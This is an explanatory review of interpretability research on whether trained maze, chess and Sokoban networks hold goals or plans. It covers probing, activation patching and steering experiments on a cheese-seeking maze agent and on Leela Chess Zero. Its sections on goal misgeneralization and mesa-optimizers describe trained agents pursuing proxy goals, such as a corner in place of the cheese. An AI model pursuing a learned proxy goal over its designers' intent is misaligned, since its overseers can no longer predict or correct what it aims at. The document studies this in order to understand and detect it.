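# Internal plans and goal representations in trained maze, chess and Sokoban networks

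## What would count as a goal or a plan inside a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. A network trained to play a game, usually called a policy network, takes in a position and outputs a probability for each available action. Good policy networks find their way through mazes, play chess about as well as strong human players, and solve puzzles that take dozens of careful moves. Training sets the weights without anyone writing down a strategy, so the trained network comes with no explanation of how it plays.

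Several research groups have studied networks trained to play games to see whether they contain anything that should count as a goal or a plan. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, run without the engine's usual search program. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. Games suit the question because researchers can describe what a sensible plan would look like on the board and can change the goal's location,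 for example by moving the cheese.

### What reward does, and where it goes after training

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar positions. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues lost 0.01 per step, gained 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each box it pushed off, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Training used these rewards to adjust all the network's weights over 250 million moves. It was model-free, meaning that the agent had no simulator or explicit model of the game to plan with.

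None of these rewards enters the network when it plays. Its input is the board, an 8×8 grid with seven possible contents for each square, plus any memory carried over from earlier moves. Deleting the reward function after training would not change how the agent plays. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that a trained system's output no longer depends on the objective that trained it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) goes further, arguing that reward strengthens some computations at the expense of others, and that the finished agent need not represent reward or seek it. Turner limits the argument to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, and grants that an agent could come to pursue reward.

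The Sokoban agent and Leela both have a value head, a second output that estimates how well the game will turn out from the current position, so they contain some estimate of future success. In the Sokoban agent, the value head and the policy output both use the same internal activations, but nothing in the architecture requires the policy to depend on the value estimate. Leela's network learned by imitation from games that an earlier version had produced with the help of a search program, not directly from reward.

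If a trained network contains a goal, training has built it into the weights, and it may differ from what the designers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward throughout training. The two goals lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object.

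### Why good play does not settle the matter

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. The cap's designer did the searching. A policy network could be similar, with training in place of the designer. It might hold many thousands of habits, each linking a kind of position to a kind of move. A chess network could, for example, favour knight moves that attack two pieces at once because of how they look on the board, without working out what happens next. With enough good habits, its play would look purposeful.

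*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a formal version of this limit. In its example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the result. The system could have either of two internal models of how treatment, blood pressure and result are related. Both models predict exactly the same data for either treatment, so observing the system cannot reveal which one it contains, or which treatment it will choose if patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the usual treatment would then succeed in 80% of cases and the alternative in 20%, so the system should keep using the usual treatment. Under the other, the usual treatment would succeed in only 40% and the alternative in 80%, so the system should switch.

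Behaviour carries some information about what is inside a network. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach sufficiently distant goals, even with a high failure rate, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover an approximation of that model from the agent's policy. But the proof covers only knowledge of how the world changes, in agents that receive their goals as instructions. A network with one fixed task might still have no stored goal.

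Observers learn more by changing the situation than by counting successes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk across a grid to a goal square. In some grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it also picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The success rate alone would not have shown that the key affected the model's moves.

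Psychologists developed a sharper test for animals decades ago. In an early experiment described in the review *Investigating habits*, animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then made the reward unpleasant by pairing it, away from the lever, with a drug that causes nausea. When the experimenter returned the animals to the lever and gave no reward, those with only modest training pressed less. Neither the lever nor their experience of pressing it had changed, so the drop must have come from some internal link between the press and its expected outcome. A pure habit has no such link and would have continued. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suggest that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour may be that a goal combines with new knowledge about the world to produce new behaviour. With a neural network, a researcher can also try to edit the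 agent's internal representation of the outcome directly.

### Four terms and four claims

An *outcome target* is an internal representation of a state of the world that the network selects actions to bring about, so that changing the representation alone redirects the network's behaviour. A *plan* is an internal representation of a sequence of future actions that influences what the agent does now. *Look-ahead* means using information about later moves to choose the current one, and *search* is look-ahead that generates and compares several sequences of actions.

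One of these can exist without another. A driver following a printed list of turns has a plan, but the list contains no destination that anyone could change to get different turns. A satellite navigator does have a destination, and entering a new one changes the whole route, including any detour around a road that closed that morning. A network can also look ahead without searching if it follows a single line of play forwards and never compares it with another. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead for Leela and state that they did not test for search. The most demanding notion in this literature is the *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' name for a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective.

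Evidence about a network can support claims of very different strength. (An *activation*, in what follows, is one number that the network computes while it processes an input.)

1. A researcher can decode information about the future, or about the goal, from the network's activations.
2. The network's output depends on that information.
3. The network evaluates predicted consequences and drops bad options.
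4. One represented outcome governs the choice, and editing it alone redirects behaviour by whatever route is then needed.

Being able to decode a network's future actions from its internal state does not by itself show that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone could predict its later outputs from its internal state, but it plans nothing. The same is true of a game-playing network that acts only on habit. If its habits are regular, the current board largely determines what it will do ten moves later, so a powerful enough decoder could predict that move whether or not the network ever uses the information.

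Hanna and Ameisen therefore set a causal standard for language models. The representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word and must also shape the words that come before it. For example, when a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of *accountant* should make it favour *an* over *a*. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction based on timing. It classes the model as improvising if interfering with the representation changes the output only at the position immediately before the word appears. Both standards go beyond bare dependence by requiring the future item to affect the present step, but they don't require the model to have considered and rejected an alternative, as the evaluation claim does.

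The outcome claim can be tested by changing the destination the network represents. Suppose a researcher edits whatever represents the cheese so that it indicates a square behind a wall. An agent with an outcome target should walk around the wall, while an agent with a habit of stepping towards the indicated square should walk into it. The four claims get harder to establish in roughly this order, although a network might satisfy the fourth without the third if it found its way to any marked square by a method that never compares options.

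Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the world, which would rule out a model-free agent from the start. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences somehow. That seems fair, since whether a model-free agent can plan is an empirical question that a definition shouldn't settle. But their definition then depends mostly on evaluation, which is the hardest part to observe. It also doesn't separately require a goal, although in classical AI a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal state. A Sokoban agent could meet all three conditions by using scattered rules about which pushes tend to work out, with no single representation of the solved puzzle.

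Some philosophers doubt that the outcome claim has a definite answer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internal states. A mouse that runs to cheese might have the goal of eating that piece, eating any cheese, or not being hungry. The red doors raise the same difficulty. This is a good objection to asking "what is the network's goal?" without qualification, but it is weaker against a specific prediction, such as that moving a particular representation to a particular square will bring the agent there by an open path. Such a prediction can fail, even if its success would be compatible with several descriptions of the goal.

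### Four tools

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict where Leela would move after its next move and the opponent's reply, and it named the correct square 92% of the time on their chess puzzles. To test whether the probe was computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the activations, they ran the same procedure on a copy of Leela with random weights and got 15%. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues instead used probes trained on the raw board as a control. A good score with a poor baseline supports the claim that the information can be decoded from the activations, but no stronger claim. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks in its experiments encoded properties their task did not require, and that probes recovered a property well above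 chance even when it was random noise.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network's output depends on particular activations. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves some activations, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the matching ones with those saved. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". If patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark. Patching activations that deal with English grammar has no effect, because they are the same in both runs. In chess, the two inputs might be positions that differ by a single pawn.

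Patching can test whether activations are necessary or sufficient, depending on its direction. Replacing activations in the original run with those from the altered input shows whether the original activations were necessary for the answer. Putting the original activations into the altered run shows whether they are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If two components do the same job, removing one may change little, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active only when the main one fails. A patching result also holds only for the kinds of input the researcher compared.

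Researchers often report such effects in *log odds*. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% is zero. When Jenner and colleagues patched one particular square in the middle of Leela's network, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15, which takes a move from 50% to about 13%, from 90% to about 58%, and from 99% to about 94%. A large effect in log odds can therefore leave the network's preferred move unchanged if that move's probability was high enough to begin with.

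*Ablation* removes a part of the computation, commonly by setting it to zero. Leela has about 1.5 million numbers that control how much information flows from one square of the board to another. Jenner and colleagues set one of them to zero, and in more than 10% of puzzles the log odds of the correct move dropped by over 1.5, enough to turn 50% into 18%. Like patching, this supports the dependence claim. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, so zeroing can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, and it may then fail for reasons unrelated to what the removed part does. This is much less of a concern here because the researchers also zeroed the 4,095 other entries in the same component and saw a far smaller effect.

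*Steering* means adding to activations, or overwriting them, to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Mini and colleagues took one channel of the maze network, a grid of activations laid out like the maze, and set a single activation in it to +5.5. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The conclusion a steering result supports depends on what the researcher edited. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues marked the squares of a short route, in the agent's activations, as ones it would never enter and pointed it down a longer route. Because they edited the route, their success is evidence of a plan that guides action. To get evidence of an outcome target, researchers have to edit the destination and leave the network to find the route.

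A failed edit also does not prove that a network lacks a goal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits when an experimenter does not devalue a reward enough. Similarly, a network that stores the cheese's location in several places can appear to have no goal if an edit changes only one copy, because the others still encode the old square.

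## Does the maze-solving network have the cheese as its goal?

The maze solver offers the most direct test for an outcome target, because the supposed target is one object on one square. Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using mazes that always had the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese later appeared elsewhere, the agent, drawn as a mouse, still moved through the mazes competently but sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

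### A mouse that learned about a corner

Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for what happens when an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

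p_agent sums over the reward functions R that the agent might be pursuing, weighting each by its prior probability η(R), while p_device sums over policies d that need not pursue any goal. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The definition is purely behavioural, and Langosco and colleagues computed the sums only for a small gridworld. For the maze, they inferred the objective from where the mouse went, and they acknowledge that other objectives could explain the same behaviour.

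The mazes come from Procgen, a set of games whose levels are generated by a program. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks that differed only in where the cheese could appear during training. For the first network it was always on the top-right square, for the second it could be anywhere in the top-right 2×2 block, and so on up to 15×15. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the first network ignored it and went to the top-right corner. Networks trained with larger regions were more likely to find cheese anywhere in the maze, though they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

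Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5×5 network. During its training, the cheese could be on any open square of the 5×5 block, so going to the corner would not have been enough. The network must have learned to respond to the cheese itself, at least in that part of the maze.

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its input is a picture of the whole maze, 64 pixels on each side, and its output is a probability for each of five actions (the four directions and standing still). It has no memory, so it computes each move from only the current picture. A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, using the same weights at every position, so information spreads only a little at each layer. The network combines information from the whole picture only at the very end. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one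 direct route between any two squares.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the top-right corner, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had the cheese outside the 5×5 training region and had a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so cheese-seeking usually carried over to locations where the cheese had never been in training.

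The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Three distances proved reliable:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. Using all three, the model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been correct in 71.4%, so the model made a little over a third fewer errors. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to chance, because the mouse's moves are sampled from the network's output probabilities.

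The cheese's distance from the corner matters most, and removing it from the model lowers the model's accuracy to 75.9%. If the mouse were a textbook reinforcement learner that valued the cheese and discounted delayed rewards, only the number of steps should matter. In one maze described by Mini and colleagues, the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect cheese on its way to the corner. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't make a two-square detour. This is roughly what one would expect from the training history, since every piece of cheese that earned a reward had been near the corner.

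The straight-line distance from the decision square is the more curious result, because walls don't affect it. If it has an effect of its own, the mouse is drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line even when the walk is long. Mini and colleagues found that its coefficient kept the same sign however they divided the data and whichever other variables they included. But the effect is small and hard to separate from that of path length, since the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. Dropping the straight-line distance lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, including this distance did not help in some of the regressions. When they fitted the model to thirteen of the fifteen networks, its coefficient was zero in three and had the wrong sign in a fourth, whereas the other two distances had the expected sign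 every time. The evidence for path length is firmer, partly because the researchers could edit a maze to lengthen the walk while keeping the straight-line distances fixed, and the mouse then became much less likely to go for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues take this regularity as evidence that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one. The statistics alone do not establish this, because a collection of fixed responses to pictures would also depend on how the maze looks and would be just as predictable. The two-goal description also omits some behaviour. In certain mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles in a dead end somewhere below the corner.

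### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. In channel 55, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They inspected the channels by eye and found eleven that tracked the cheese.

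It is not very surprising that such channels exist, since the cheese has its own colour and a convolutional layer that responds to it in one place will respond to it in any other. The more important question is whether the rest of the network uses these channels, and for what. Mini and colleagues got a first hint by setting all of channel 55 to zero, which made cheese-seeking slightly but consistently weaker and changed nothing else that they saw.

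Mini and colleagues' main test was a form of activation patching. If the eleven channels convey only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should make no difference to the mouse. Activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should make a difference. Across 200 mazes, they found that the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese's location differed and in 11% when it was the same.

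It makes sense that the 40% is not higher, because many other cheese locations require the same move at the decision square or are too far away to affect the mouse. The 11% is harder to explain, because it should be close to zero if the hypothesis is right. The channels evidently carry some information besides the position of the cheese.

A second measurement makes this clearer. The researchers took every open square in 30 mazes and averaged how much the swap changed the action probabilities:

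| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels respond to where the cheese is, as the hypothesis predicts. But a swap that leaves the cheese in place still has about 70% of the effect of one that moves it. Mini and colleagues concede these results are weaker than they expected. They suspect the average obscures large changes on a few important squares because the changes everywhere else are tiny. This is plausible, since most squares in a maze offer no real choice.

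In individual mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner usually sent the mouse to the top-right corner. The mouse tends to do the same when real cheese is that far from its usual place. So the swap changes where the cheese appears to be, but the later layers still determine whether the mouse goes there.

### Retargeting the mouse with one number

Writing a location into the network by hand is a stricter test than copying one from another maze. The +5.5 edit described earlier did this by changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a value that Mini and colleagues had tuned on one maze. The edit gave a location but no route, yet the redirected mouse followed the corridors to get there. The later layers must therefore combine the marked location with the layout of the walls.

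The edit did not work everywhere. It was most reliable for targets towards the upper right, and sometimes the mouse ignored the marked place just as it sometimes ignores cheese. To measure this, the researchers took 100 mazes, removed the cheese, made each open square the target in turn, and calculated how readily the mouse would walk straight there. Their measure is the *normalised path probability*:

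P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the direct route to the target, and each p is the probability the network gives to the correct move at that step. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. Suppose a route has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324, so the mouse has about a one-in-three chance of walking the route without a wrong move. The route's score is the fourth root of 0.324, or about 0.75. Taking the root keeps long routes from scoring badly just because they have more steps.

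In 13×13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. These per-step probabilities multiply along a route, so the small difference grows with distance. Over ten steps, the chance of a perfect walk is 1.3% at 0.647 per step and 2.6% at 0.695. Both chances are low, but the measure is strict, since a mouse that hesitates for one turn and then arrives counts as a failure.

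The scores also mean little without a comparison. In a corridor, the only alternatives to the correct move are turning back and standing still, so any competent maze-walker will score fairly well even on squares it has no special tendency to visit. Mini and colleagues therefore plotted heatmaps that colour each square by its score, with and without the edit. The unedited mouse already scores well along the route to the top-right corner. The edit raised scores at every distance from that route, but they were still lower for targets farther from it.

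Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has further cheese-tracking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. That may well be right, and it fits their finding that editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when the single-channel edit was larger. But the edits may also have done worse because one large number on an otherwise normal grid is a poor imitation of the whole pattern of activations that real cheese produces.

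### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse by adding and subtracting whole sets of activations from the same layer. Write A(m, c, s) for the layer's activations in maze m, with the cheese at c and the mouse at s, and let s₀ be the mouse's starting square. The *cheese vector* is the difference that the cheese makes:

v_cheese = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, no cheese, s₀)

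The *top-right vector* compares two versions of a maze. In the altered version, m′, an extra passage lets the mouse reach a square higher up in the top-right corner:

v_top-right = A(m′, c, s₀) − A(m, c, s₀)

Turner, a co-author of the study, gives this definition in a follow-up post, and the study's appendix is consistent with it. The formula in the study's main text swaps the two mazes and leaves the cheese out of one of them, apparently by mistake.

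The researchers computed each vector once, with the mouse on its starting square, then added α times the vector to the layer's activations at every step of the run. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector (α = −1) made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it (α = +1) did nothing. Adding the top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. General damage to the network does not explain these effects, because adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

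Turner could not explain the asymmetry. For the cheese vector, co-author Peli Grietzer proposed that subtracting it stops the network from detecting cheese at that spot. Adding it would then only strengthen the signal for cheese the network has already detected, which should make no difference. Two results support the proposal. A cheese vector from one maze works in another, but only if the cheese there is within about two squares of the same position. Mini and colleagues also found that in several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave just as it did with no cheese in the maze. In a few others it did not, so the proposal is at best a good approximation.

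The same idea seems to work for the top-right vector, although Mini and colleagues suggest something else, that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner and that the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector ought to lower the priority, and it has no such effect. Consider instead what the addition does on the starting square:

A(m, c, s₀) + v_top-right = A(m′, c, s₀)

The right-hand side is exactly what the layer would contain if the extra passage were there. Everything later in the network depends only on this layer, so on that square the steered network must behave as the unsteered network would in the altered maze. A real passage to the far corner does make the mouse more likely to go there, as Grietzer had already noticed. Subtracting the vector removes signs of a passage that the maze never had, so there is no reason for it to change the mouse's behavior. On other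 squares the equation holds only roughly, so this explanation is a conjecture for most of the run. A researcher could test it by comparing the steered mouse, square by square, with an unsteered mouse in the altered maze.

One of Turner's failures supports the same conclusion. A top-right vector from a very small maze sent the mouse to the middle when it was added in a large maze. A small maze fills only part of the picture, so its top-right corner may well be where the middle of a large maze would be. If the vector had represented "go to the corner" in any maze, it should have sent the mouse to the corner of the large one.

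Turner repeated the 5×5 network's cheese-vector experiment on the other networks in the series and found that it worked on every one that ever goes out of its way for cheese. The 1×1 network never does, and the 2×2 network rarely does.

### Several goals, or perception and response?

Mini and colleagues ran the project to test *shard theory*, the view that reinforcement learning produces agents made up of many "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. A shard should be most active in situations like those in which the agent earned reward, and it should consist of smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately. On this reading, the mouse has a cheese shard and a corner shard. The cheese shard weakens as the cheese gets farther from the corner, because those situations resemble training less. The eleven cheese-tracking channels would be parts of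 the cheese shard. Editing one of them, channel 42, steers the mouse only in certain areas of the maze, while channels 55 and 88 have broader effects.

When the results first appeared, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese rather than as the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese ought to change the belief. Grietzer replied that the channels seem to start different computations, each of which encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so that each channel acts as a "perceptual gate". Another team member answered that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the mouse to a place that normally tracks the cheese, and that any motivation must eventually reduce to operations that are not themselves motivated. The team agreed with the reader that editing an agent's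 beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent with complicated plans.

The reply about shorthand is reasonable, but it weakens the claim. A thermostat also has a part that responds to the temperature and a part that switches on the heating, and together they draw the room towards a set temperature. The setting is a target and the thermometer reading only a percept because they are separate and someone can change either one alone. In the maze network, every successful edit changes the equivalent of the reading. The +5.5 edit makes cheese appear to be on another square, subtracting the cheese vector makes it appear to be absent, and adding the top-right vector probably makes a passage appear to be open. Nobody has found an edit that changes how the mouse responds to the cheese, for instance by making it avoid the cheese, while leaving the cheese in place on the network's internal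 map.

The edits rule out some simple accounts. Marking a different square can redirect the mouse, so it does not merely have a habit of going up and right. It also takes the corridors, so it does not head straight for the cheese regardless of walls. But on both the shard reading and the perception reading, moving the mark should redirect the mouse, so retargeting cannot decide between them. The result is also hard to tell apart from that of moving the cheese in the picture, and any mouse that responds to cheese would follow the moved cheese.

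Later layers give a better view of how the network gets from perception to action. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a post from July 2023, compared two mazes that differed by one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 differed strongly between the two mazes. A high total in this channel roughly means "go up", and high values occur only around the mouse, not around the cheese. In large mazes with the cheese in its usual region, a high total meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases with a high total, but this usually did not lead to the cheese. Channel 73 does the same for "go right".

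The next test used 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. Editing channel 121 raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. So the channel was part of the reason the mouse had been going to the wrong place, though clearly not all of it.

By this stage, the network has converted a location in the maze into a direction from the mouse's position, and the same channel sends the mouse towards the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. The post suggests that many components each contribute towards a particular move and that the last layers add up these contributions. A reader described this as essentially the shard picture, and the author agreed. The description fits equally well with many learned responses competing to determine the next step. If separate cheese and corner shards exist, they must already share output channels at this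 stage, and nobody has traced them back to where they are separate.

There is also evidence that the network can represent the cheese without pursuing it. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 study of the same network, found that probes could tell from almost any layer whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a probe can read the same fact from the input image. But adding cheese changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was near it, and the cheese's effect on the later layers faded sharply once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal. The study used mazes with no inner walls, which did not appear in training, and it did not edit any activations. Still, its finding that information about distant cheese is present but has little influence fits the behavioural statistics.

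The corner might be a better candidate for a goal than the cheese, since it has no object on it for the network to detect, but the evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) tested one of the Langosco networks in a maze without cheese, and the network gave more than 80% probability to going up. In a second maze, where the way to the corner began with a step to the left, it chose left with 96% probability. This suggests that the network seeks the corner by whatever route is open, but the second result comes from a single maze. *Exploring shard-like behavior* found that in mazes without inner walls, the mouse preferred the corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle, its moves had no clear direction, although an empty maze should be the easiest for an agent whose goal is the corner.

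A more recent master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, gives another reason for caution about steering. It applied similar methods to a smaller network that plays Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects coloured keys in a fixed order before it reaches a gem. In this network, the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, at different strengths, so no object had a dedicated channel. In a test maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it still found its way there, even though the edit specified neither a location nor a key. According to the thesis, activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects keys, so the edit imitates a later stage of the game,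 but it may not work through the pathway that the network normally uses to choose a target.

The cheese-tracking channels partly meet the definition of an outcome target. Changing only the location they mark can redirect the mouse, which then finds its own route around the walls. But the mark has much less influence away from the route to the top-right corner, and it represents where the cheese is. No experiment has found anything in the network that represents reaching the cheese as the result to bring about. The simpler description is that the network tracks a location and has learned to approach it, most strongly in situations like those it was trained on.

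## Does the chess network Leela represent its future moves?

The maze network's input image shows the cheese, so a channel that follows the cheese may reflect only perception. A future chess move is not visible on the board, so a network that represents one must have worked it out from the position. Jenner and colleagues looked for such representations in Leela's policy network, using positions where the right move now depends on a particular later move. They count each player's move separately, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move.

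### A separate set of activations for each square

Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. Similarly, Leela keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares of the board, and its 15 layers update these lists one after another. The network has 109 million parameters according to Jenner and colleagues, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives about 95 million for the same network.

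Information passes between squares through *attention*. Each layer has 24 attention heads (360 in all), and each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square takes from each of the others. After the last layer, the network scores each possible move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (its *target square*). Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that, inside the network too, information about a later move would be on the squares that move involves.

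The network's input lists, for every square, the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to learn this geometry from scratch. The original version also receives the seven previous positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to use only the current position, because their experiments alter positions and an altered position has no real history. The retrained version plays as well as the original.

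Leela normally uses a search program that tries many continuations before each move. With search, it is one of the strongest chess engines, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions with newer networks have won tournaments against Stockfish, the usual champion. Jenner and colleagues ran the network alone, so it processed each position once and output its move probabilities. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller Leela network has reached a Lichess rating above 2600, which is far above most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

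### Learning from a search

The Leela project trained this network by supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce given answers. The answers came from games that an earlier network had played against itself with the help of search. The search explores possible continuations step by step. At each position s that it passes through, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

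Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search therefore favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the new policy network learns to predict the share of visits each move receives. If 480 of 600 visits went to a knight sacrifice, for example, the network would learn to give that sacrifice a probability of 80%. The value head learns to predict the final result of the game.

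Leela's network was trained to reproduce, in a single pass, the answers of a search that looks ahead and scores checkmates exactly, from the rules. Monroe and colleagues, who trained a later Leela network in a similar way, describe the process as "distilling a search-augmented version of one model into another". Look-ahead inside Leela is therefore less surprising than it would be in an agent that had learned only from its own rewards, and it is not evidence that reward alone would produce look-ahead.

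But the policy answers cover only the current move and leave out the line of play that led the search to choose it, so the network could match them by any method that worked, including recognising familiar kinds of position. Nobody rewarded this network for winning either, so winning influenced the policy only through the search's choice of moves.

### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Human players choose many moves by intuition, and a strong network could do the same. The researchers wanted positions where intuition would probably fail, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage. Lichess also lists the *principal variation*, the best sequence of moves for both sides.

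To find the difficult puzzles, they used a much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave no more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the solution.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves when it received the positions one at a time.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

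The first condition removes puzzles that simple pattern-matching can solve. The second is needed because the experiments look for one specific future move. If Leela had failed a puzzle, it might have been following any of many wrong lines, and the researchers would not have known which to look for. The third condition makes the opponent's reply nearly certain, since the third move would otherwise depend on it. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and obtained 23,601.

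Jenner and colleagues set these thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve their results. However, they do seem to have decided to filter puzzles with a weak network because of early results. In a post about the project, Jenner writes that the first experiments, on a broader set of puzzles, gave noisy results and often small effects, and that the filter immediately made the results cleaner. This is a legitimate way to find a mechanism, but it means that the percentages below describe a small and favourable set of positions. Jenner's impression is that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, where Leela makes many of the sound decisions that make it strong.

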